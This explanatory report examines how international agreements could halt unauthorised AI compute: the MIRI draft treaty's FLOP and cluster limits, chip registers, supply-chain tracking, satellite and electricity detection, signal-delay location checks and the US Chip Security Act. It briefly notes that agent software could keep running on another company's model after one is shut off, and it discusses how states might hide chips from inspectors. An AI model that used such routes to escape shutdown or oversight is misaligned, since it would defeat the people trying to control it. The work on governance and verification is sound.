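# Halting Unauthorised AI Compute under International Agreements

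## What does it mean to halt unauthorised AI compute?

Halting unauthorised AI compute means stopping computer chips from training or running artificial intelligence (AI) models in ways that an international agreement forbids. "Compute" means the computing power used for AI models, and also the chips that supply it. Several groups of researchers and campaigners have drafted agreements that would limit how much compute anyone may use, mostly because they fear that companies or states will build AI systems too capable for people to control. None of these agreements is in force. Enforcing a limit would also require a halt capability, which consists of the technical means and legal authority to stop a violator's computing, and a way for other states to confirm that it has stopped.

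*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty of fifteen articles. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that bans large training runs, gathers AI chips into data centres open to inspection, and restricts some research. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the inspections and propose changes to the treaty's numerical limits, and either of the two leading countries could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet.

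### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor built mainly to do the arithmetic in AI models. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), and most GPUs are designed by the American company Nvidia. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is another kind. Data centres hold thousands of these chips, wired together so that many can work on one job.

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. In training, chips set the weights by repeatedly running data through the model, measuring how far off its output is and adjusting the weights slightly. Developers start with pre-training on huge general datasets, then use post-training to adapt the model to particular tasks. Inference means running the model with its weights fixed, as happens each time someone asks a chatbot a question.

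Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, takes far more chips than running it. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that such a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, and can then run on a single cluster of only a few. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. A government that wants to prevent a dangerous model therefore has a much larger operation to look for during training than afterwards, which is why most proposals concentrate on training.

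The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it performs, each of which is a single arithmetic step on decimal numbers. These totals are written as powers of ten, so 10²⁴ is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or cluster works. The total is speed multiplied by time, so a small cluster can finish a big run if it operates long enough without interruption.

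H100-equivalents are a common unit for comparing the computing capacity of clusters that use different chips. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement rates it at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

### Why the proposals act on chips

A trained model is a file, and Barnett puts the weights of the top openly published models at around 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett argues that a state might delete every copy of a dangerous model and still be unable to prove it to a rival. Chips are easier to keep track of because an inspector can count them, read their serial numbers and check whether they have power. Buying them also creates records. Fithian points out that a business that buys $10 million of computer equipment will certainly tell the US tax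 authority, because otherwise it loses a large tax saving.

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The Dutch firm ASML alone makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print their circuits. According to Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and ASML depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for the mirrors. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, according to Scher and colleagues. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, count three producers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The main qualification is China, whose emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips, though Fithian thinks it is still far from managing without foreign parts.

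Compute also appeals to treaty drafters because an operator can estimate how much a training run will use before it begins. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), who propose a "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, similarly argue that tests for dangerous capabilities miss dangers the testers have not thought of, whereas a FLOP total is an objective number. Both groups accept that compute is only a proxy for danger, and that the relationship between the two changes. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so any fixed limit allows more capable models as time passes.

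### Four things called a "kill switch"

In the American debate of 2026, "kill switch" became the popular term for all of this. USA Today describes it as a catch-all term for any guardrail that could stop AI agents (models that act on their own in other computer systems) from doing something unwanted. People use the phrase for at least four acts, and an agreement on compute needs some of them more than others.

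To some people, halting AI compute means switching off one model, which has already happened. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a private letter restricting foreign access to its model Claude Fable 5. ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* recounts that the model had gone live that Tuesday as the most powerful in the world and was offline by Friday. Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, so it cut off everyone, according to Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*. The order took no chips out of service. Switching off one model may also fail to stop an agent. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says in USA Today that the software that turns a model into an agent is small and can carry on with another company's model if it loses its connection to the first.

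Engineers more often mean a switch inside a chip that would disable it on command or when a permission runs out. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) treats a full-chip kill switch as the bluntest tool available, since it also disrupts every other job sharing the system, and argues for selectively slowing chips instead. Engineers don't yet know whether they can build chip locks that a determined owner can't defeat.

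Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that stopping computation in one data centre "could be trivially easy" by pulling the plug, cutting the power or blocking the internet connection. The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) gives the impression that there is no single plug to pull, because AI services run across many data centres with backup systems. The two accounts are compatible because Vermeer is talking about a site and the newspaper about a service, which a company can move to another site.

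PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* applies the term to the supply of new chips. PauseAI writes that ASML's lithography machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan, so in some ways the pause button already exists. Using the switches would not stop chips already in use. In October 2026, Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than two dozen co-authors proposed a more elaborate plan of this type, called a "hardwired pause". Factories would stop making chips capable of training new frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training. Older chips would need monitoring until their owners phased them out.

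An agreement on compute needs the data-centre switch most. The MIRI draft relies on it as the fallback for everything else. Where inspectors cannot establish what a set of chips is doing, the operator must power them off, and someone must keep verifying that they stay off. Control over supply is nearly as important, because new chips would otherwise accumulate out of the inspectors' sight, so the draft stops production at any factory whose output the coalition cannot track. A switch in each chip would make enforcement cheaper and less intrusive. Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation among the methods the coalition may use, but their scheme does not depend on it.

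Switching off a single model mostly addresses a different problem, a product that misbehaves. The exception is a model that is already dangerous to run. Barnett argues that the restrictions would then have to cover inference, including on every small cluster able to run the model, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult. Scher and colleagues left inference mostly free because, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research themselves. Much of their draft's leniency towards ordinary AI use depends on that judgement, which goes out of date quickly.

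### Three ways for compute to be unauthorised

The simplest case is forbidden use of declared chips. A declared facility is a data centre whose location and chips a state has reported under the agreement. Its operator might tell inspectors that the chips are serving an existing chatbot while using some of them to train a new model. The inspectors know where the chips are, but it is hard for them to see what the chips are being used for. Whether a training run is legal also depends on more than its size. Under the MIRI draft, a medium-sized run is unauthorised if the operator never reported it, if American and Chinese inspectors on site have not approved it in writing, or if it uses a training technique that is not on an approved list.

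States would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find and register every cluster of chips above the size limit. After that, an undeclared cluster above the limit would be a violation whatever it was used for, even weather forecasting. Smaller sets of chips could lawfully stay outside the system unless their owner networked them into something larger, rotated them among sites to defeat monitoring, or used them for prohibited training. With undeclared chips, a halt depends on finding the hardware in the first place.

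The remaining case is chips in states outside the agreement. "Unauthorised" is a slightly awkward word for these, because a state that never signed has broken no promise. The draft still provides for stopping those chips if they are training something dangerous, on the reasoning that superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone. It denies non-members AI chips and chip-making equipment by default and, as a last resort, allows members to take action against a project in a non-member state. Stopping compute there seems closer to coercion than to enforcing a contract, and it would need other tools and another justification.

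Koopmanschap and Barten divide the problem by where the chips are. Their three tasks are to prevent violations on monitored chips, to steer newly made chips into monitored facilities, and to find existing chips that somebody has hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the amount of compute that matters shrinks. Their scheme ends once a violation is detected and doesn't cover how to respond to a state that refuses to comply.

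### The limits in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty requires training runs above 10²² FLOP to be reported in advance, approved and monitored, and it prohibits runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. It also prohibits post-training above 10²³ FLOP, including any further training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models already above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of them, so nobody could stop people from running those models, but a treaty might still prevent large modifications to them.

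These thresholds are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the proposed ceiling, and MIRI reports that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The treaty would ban training runs of a size that companies had already completed many times. Scher and colleagues argue that the low thresholds leave a margin for better algorithms, and they point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of existing capital ships. They also call their figures guesses that need more study.

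In addition to the limits on training, no one may keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university lab has. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together on a job, or have links between machines faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is more than internet connections outside data centres usually offer. A cluster is also too large if its chips have more total memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes). This rule is meant to hinder people who would spread one training run over many small sites.

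The largest lawful private cluster, 16 H100s, peaks at about 3.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on 8-bit numbers, about twice its speed on 16-bit ones. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation, a figure they call realistic but optimistic. At the resulting 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, the cluster would reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, but would have to run continuously for two years to reach the banned size of 10²⁴ FLOP.

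The same calculation for larger clusters, on the generous assumption that they are just as efficient, gives these times:

| H100s in the cluster | To 10²² FLOP (monitoring) | To 10²³ FLOP (post-training ban) | To 10²⁴ FLOP (training ban) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours |

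A big declared data centre could cross the prohibited line in an afternoon, so occasional visits would be useless there, and the draft calls for continuous on-site verification. A lawful private cluster of 16 chips would take two years to cross it by training a model from scratch, which leaves a long time to notice a secret run. But the ban on post-training starts at a tenth of the compute, which the same cluster could reach in about ten weeks. The hardware limit would therefore be much less of an obstacle to someone heavily modifying a published model than to someone training a new one.

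Scher and colleagues closed one loophole in how operations are counted. An operator might try to halve its total by doing the work in 8-bit numbers and converting the count to 16-bit equivalents. The draft defines the total as the converted figure or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher.

### How other proposals set the line

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four specify compute thresholds, while the others deal with verification and don't specify any. The four are the MIRI draft, the Compute Pause Button, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. The last two also limit the speed of a cluster. The H100 figures in the table are conversions at the chip's 16-bit speed.

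| Proposal | Training banned above | Training needs a licence or monitoring above | Cluster banned above | Cluster needs a licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI draft) | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | no limit | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | not given | not given | not given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s) | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s (about 100 H100s) |
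| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s) | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s) |

The strictest and loosest bans set ceilings of 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Under the worked example's assumptions, 100,000 H100s would take just under four months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. Fithian estimated that GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and those chips are probably faster than H100s. This rough comparison suggests that frontier models have already reached 10²⁷ FLOP, so a treaty with that ceiling would stop the next generation of models but not the current one. A ceiling of 10²⁴ would limit new training to well below the level of GPT-4.

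A low compute ceiling makes enforcement harder because smaller clusters can reach it. Running at full speed, a cluster just small enough to need no licence would take about 300 years to reach the banned total under *A Narrow Path*, about 30 years under *Keep the Future Human*, and two years under the MIRI draft. Under the MIRI draft, even a university-sized cluster could reach the total, so inspectors would have far more sites to worry about, and far smaller ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the 16-chip limit will be challenging to enforce and might even have to be lowered to 8.

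### How ready the parts are

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, July 2025), written by three of the MIRI draft's four authors, grades 35 measures that a halt would need. It grades a measure high if no technological hurdle stands in its way, medium if it still needs significant effort before real-world use, and low if it lacks even a working prototype and important aspects are still undefined. It grades 15 measures high, 12 medium and 8 low.

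The high grades mostly went to measures that are possible with existing institutions: tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors, inspecting data centres, defining compute thresholds, and verifiably shutting down chip factories. Consolidating chips into declared data centres got a medium grade, as did inference-only hardware, which the hardwired pause would later depend on. The low grades included chips that report their own location, controls built into chips, software monitoring, and any oversight of consumer computers.

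Barnett and colleagues describe the grades as preliminary best estimates. The grades concern only the technology, so the high one for espionage is of little use to a diplomat. The high grade for "monitor or restrict at the datacenter level" also looks generous, because it covers both switching chips off, which is easy, and working out from external measurements what they are computing, which is much harder.

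Of the four kill switches, the two that an agreement needs most, cutting power to a known data centre and closing a known factory, both rate high. Most of the low grades go to technology that would let permitted work continue without foreign inspectors in the building. Scher and colleagues conclude that until on-chip monitoring matures, verification would probably require either continuous on-site monitoring or chips that stay switched off.

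## How much of the world's AI compute can states find and count?

Enforcers can easily cut the power to a data centre if they know where it is and have the authority to enter. A halt therefore reaches only the chips whose location they know. Better technology has not removed this limit. Scher and colleagues point out that owners of hidden chips could decline to install the new firmware, or built-in software, that remote monitoring would depend on. They also reject a purely voluntary scheme, because the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips.

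Koopmanschap and Barten define success for each of their three sub-problems. For chips already under monitoring, success means that no monitored facility breaks the agreement. If inspectors lose confidence in their methods, they can shut a whole facility down from a single point. For new chips, success means that every chip that matters goes into a monitored facility. If tracking fails, the parties can stop production, because only a handful of factories make the chips. For existing chips outside the system, success means that no facility above the compute threshold stays unknown. If the search fails, there is no equivalent fallback, and inspectors see only the compute that owners chose to show them.

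Good tracking of new chips would make the search much easier. Hidden facilities could get no more chips, so states would need to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement began. Scher and colleagues estimate that AI chips last a few years, so a hidden stock would also lose value over time. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. If that changed, they expect the factory would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

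### How many chips there are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the AI industry, estimates in *Largest AI Data Center* that the world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents of AI compute on 31 March 2026. Epoch AI divides each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten use the same total but call it 20.2 million chips, although the number of physical chips is different. The MIRI draft defines an H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed, so a treaty register might give a slightly different total for the same building.

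Nobody has counted these chips one by one. Epoch AI infers the total from financial reports and analysts' estimates for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. To identify the owners, it also uses what buyers disclose, according to its *AI Chip Owners*. Koopmanschap and Barten report that this method traces 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents, or 78 percent, to particular companies. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

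The traced share is high mostly because the industry is concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so anyone who can read those five companies' accounts can count most of it.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal which building it is in. To locate chips, Epoch AI uses satellite images, public permits and company documents. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* placed about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at 13 American sites, around 15 percent of the stock at the time. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on that share, which is now out of date. The located share had reached 26 percent (5.2 million) by the end of March 2026, and in September Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put it at 44 percent, across 86 sites. Epoch AI was expanding the project during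 that time, so the 44 percent is better read as a measure of effort so far than as a limit on what open sources can find. But it started with the largest sites, and each remaining site will probably take more work.

Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would still leave on the order of a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. That is about as many as the largest known AI data centre holds, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI's *Data Centers* puts at 1.11 million. With only a thousand of them wired together, a violator could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans training, in 12 days. For this reason, Scher and colleagues care about the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Even if inspectors monitored 99 percent of the March 2026 stock, the remaining 1 percent would equal about 200,000 H100s.

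### Sales and production records

The MIRI draft would have governments collect several years of sales records from chip designers and from companies that build chips into servers, such as Dell and Supermicro. Officials would then compare the sales with the clusters owners had declared. Foreign inspectors might check only samples of the records. Scher and colleagues rate these records as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters as small as 16 H100s. They expect that even classified government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

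Monitoring of new chips would begin in the factories that make the memory and processors, and continue through testing, packaging, assembly and shipping until someone installs the chips in a declared facility. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction, since otherwise an owner could report chips as scrap and repair them later. The agreement's governing council could also cap yearly production to stop a state from stockpiling chips and then withdrawing.

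The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 offers a precedent. It allowed inspectors to watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years, weighing vehicles leaving the sites and X-raying some of them. Chips are harder to monitor, as Scher and colleagues admit, because nobody can tell what a chip does by looking at its outside.

Existing smuggling gives some idea of how these records fail. The United States bars exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have nevertheless brought in between 100,000 and 1 million H100s. The range is wide because, as CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* puts it, the diversion is indisputable but its exact volume is unknown. (CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is a research organisation at Georgetown University.)

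States often lose track of chips after a legal first sale. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes shell companies that buy chips in countries that face no restrictions and then pass them on. In one deal that Bloomberg uncovered, more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company within six months. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a case in which the Chinese company Huawei allegedly used front companies to buy more than 2 million chips directly from the manufacturer, TSMC. Watching factories would not necessarily have helped in that case, because TSMC's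 records would have shown every chip but listed the wrong customer.

Nvidia once argued that there was no such smuggling, and dropped the claim only after the US Justice Department brought indictments in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*. By October 2026 it was calling the diversion insignificant beside the computing capacity China already has, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports. This may be a fair defence of export controls, which are meant to slow a country down, but it does not apply to a halt. Even the lowest estimate, 100,000 H100s, would be enough to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours if the chips were gathered in one place.

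The smuggling record is only a partial guide to how a treaty would work. China has little reason to help enforce American export rules, but under the MIRI draft it would be one of two leading members and would have a duty to find the same chips. That would make private smuggling harder. A government that wanted to cheat would still control its own customs service and police, so the present gaps in enforcement seem a better guide to government cheating than to private smuggling.

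### Registers

The MIRI draft treaty would require each member state to send the Coalition Technical Body a register of its clusters above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, and an updated version at least every 90 days. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. A state would also have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips, even within its own borders. The Technical Body would have to approve the move, and its inspectors could watch.

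Governments have strong tools for finding chips on their own territory. They can make reporting compulsory, question the technicians who build data centres, and run sting operations against illegal dealers. Scher and colleagues also suggest buying chips from their owners or offering cheap electricity to owners who move them into a monitored facility. Those who moved their chips would still own them and could use them remotely for permitted work. Data centres above 10,000 H100-equivalents could mostly stay where they are, while clusters below 1,000 would have to move.

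An appendix to the draft sets out a more gradual timetable, which doesn't quite match the 120-day deadline. Authorities would bring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10, and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters, between 16 and 100, would take until the second year. Most of the world's AI compute is in a few very large clusters, so the early steps would cover most of it.

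On these dates, monitoring would generally begin shortly before a cluster of each size could finish a banned training run, which would take 100 H100s 117 days. But the draft sets a lower limit for post-training, which 100 H100s could reach in about 12 days, nearly three months before monitoring of them began.

A register also contains only what the state puts in it. Scher and colleagues therefore treat other governments' confidence in a state's search as a separate problem from the search itself. They worry more about clusters a state hides than about ones it overlooks. Satellites, informants and challenge inspections are mainly ways for states to check on each other.

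### Satellite images and electricity records

From above, a data centre differs from other buildings mostly in its cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts (MW) of heat but needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. It removes this heat with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. A row of towers beside such a small building stands out, because in the United States only 3 percent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

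Cooling equipment no longer distinguishes an AI facility from other buildings once the facility is small enough. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, operators can use air-cooled chillers of the kind found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container, with condensers like those of the packaged air-conditioning units on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. Sharper pictures from aircraft don't solve the problem, because they still show only the outside of the facility, and a state can refuse permission for the flights.

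The best test so far comes from Joshua Clymer, who built a program in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four below, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. These misses show that the program can miss small data centres, but four sites are far too few to establish the size at which detection fails. The result also leaves out false alarms, which would matter in a search of a whole country because inspectors would have to look into each one.

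Electricity records can also help states find AI chips, because chips in steady use draw power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Scher and colleagues note that one H100 uses 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, and that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them needs transmission lines visible even in public satellite images. They suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data centre.

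An electricity company can still notice the steady demand of a 10 MW data centre, but paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites alone. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as a 0.1 MW data centre. Finding data centres by their electricity use also depends on cooperation from electricity companies, which a cheating state would be unlikely to allow.

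Koopmanschap and Barten take the number of data centres from a 2023 study by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who estimated with 70 percent confidence that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide exceeded 10 MW. Pilz and Heim also estimated that 10,000 to 30,000 exceeded 0.1 MW. Both ranges include data centres that do no AI work. Pilz and Heim thought their count above 10 MW was probably too low because they lacked data on Chinese facilities and on companies' private ones. The count also predates much of the boom in building AI data centres.

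| Facility size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres above this power (2023) | Time to a banned training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | no direct estimate | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 10,000 to 30,000 | 117 days |

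Detection weakens sharply below about 10,000 H100-equivalents because, as the table shows, the visible clue fades just as the number of buildings to check rises by a factor of ten or more. Scher and colleagues similarly think that clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy to find, that the difficulty at 1,000 is unclear, and that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their figure rests on one analysis of public data, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

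Better chips will also fit more compute under the same 10 MW. Colossus 2 uses 946 MW for its computing equipment, or about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A 10 MW site with the same equipment would already hold nearly 12,000 H100-equivalents.

### Concealment, informants and inspections

All of these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide compute. An owner can pay to weaken the visual and electrical clues, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that with deliberate concealment no one can fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents. They still think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal, because the builder would have to evade several independent detection methods at once. For example, a building that looks ordinary from above may still use a suspicious amount of electricity. They put the upper bound for a hidden cluster at about a million H100-equivalents,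 which is how many they think tracing might fail to account for. This bound is based on chip sales, so disguising a building doesn't raise it.

Large secret projects also need many people, any of whom might talk. The MIRI draft would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials who report a violation, along with their families. It would void any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from reporting, and members would offer them asylum. Scher and colleagues say the existing nuclear safeguards contain no such explicit protection. They rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking on other states at every cluster size down to 16 H100s, but this is an untested judgement. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about small sites, which employ fewer people and leave fewer traces.

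When a tip or an image points to a particular building, a state can request a challenge inspection. If the governing council agrees, the host state must give access within 24 hours. In the meantime, other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The requesting state and the host must both approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues expect it to be obvious to inspectors inside whether the building is a data centre, because racks of servers and their cooling are hard to mistake for anything else.

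The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year on any one party's territory, unless the council agrees to change the number. The cap doesn't affect routine monitoring of declared facilities. At 20 a year, inspecting 1,000 suspicious buildings in one country would take 50 years, so other methods would first have to narrow the list to a few strongly suspected sites.

### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

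A chip could also help to show where it is. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with proof of its identity. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time between message and reply sets a maximum distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

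A slow reply proves much less, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light and seldom follow a straight line. A reply after 40 milliseconds might come from a chip 6,000 kilometres away or from one nearby with a poor connection. The method can show that a chip isn't somewhere forbidden, but it can't pinpoint its location. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says the method is much less precise than satellite navigation but harder to fake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that satellite signals also have trouble getting through data-centre walls.

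Transformer mentions research suggesting that rolling out the necessary firmware update might cost less than a million dollars. CSET calls the cost of location verification feasible but "non-trivial". Both can be right, since a working system also needs landmarks, someone to run them and inspectors to follow up. CSET compared several methods of locating chips and preferred signal delay, backed by physical inspections, to video tours, inventory software and other options. It also warned that signal delay has significant shortcomings, which it thinks have received too little attention.

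Chips in a truck or a warehouse don't reply to location checks, so IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using signal delay as a first check and sending inspectors when something looks odd. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* warns that someone with physical access to a chip might extract the secret key that proves its identity, and proposes recognising each chip by small peculiarities of its hardware instead. Location checks also would not detect someone remotely using a chip that is where it should be. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres.

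For these reasons, Scher and colleagues treat firmware tracking as a supplement that works better against individuals and companies than against states. It would be more useful with a complete register of chips. CSET recommends that a single body know where every chip should be, even after several changes of owner. If a listed chip then failed to report for a long time, that would be a reason to investigate, but an unlisted chip could do so without anyone noticing.

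### The Chip Security Act

The nearest thing to a legal requirement of this kind is the US Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling bill introduced in May 2025. It would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported in early December 2026 that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, had given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The Act was not yet law then, but it is likely to become law because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

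*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Commerce would have a year to introduce the requirement, instead of the original bill's 180 days. It could choose among several kinds of mechanism, including signals from the chip and "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Companies would also have to report any signs of tampering and any chips whose location they could not confirm. Stronger mechanisms might take about four years to become compulsory, if they ever did. The final version may differ slightly, although Eastland's sources described the changes to the bill as minimal.

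Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an audit is of little use if the owner knows when it is coming and can move chips beforehand. The text would also allow, but not require, Commerce to record the location and user of every exported chip. Rehman wants the record to be compulsory, partly because it could help verify a later treaty. This seems right, since the record would give inspectors an independent list to compare with other states' registers.

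In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirement "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia apparently took a different view in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm Foster's account.

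Foster has an interest in the bill's success, so his account alone would be weak evidence. But on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which checks the identity and location of their chips for government audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 processors. This is good evidence that tracking cooperative customers is feasible, but little evidence about customers who are trying to cheat.

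Other critics question the purpose of tracking chips more than its technical feasibility. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* argues that the United States no longer has clear, multilateral standards for where AI chips may go, so the bill would enforce limits that nobody has properly defined. An international agreement would at least set those standards.

The Act would not itself give officials a way to halt chips. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause under which the Act may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) If officials discovered a diverted chip, they would still need the host country's government to act. The Act also applies only to chips sent abroad, so it would create no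 record of chips that stay in the United States, which has more large AI data centres than any other country, or of chips that China makes for itself.

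## How can inspectors tell what known chips are being used for?

To halt only unauthorised compute, inspectors need to check what the chips are doing, which is called workload verification. If they know only where the chips are, they can either leave the data centre running and trust its operator, or shut all of it down, including the work that the agreement allows.

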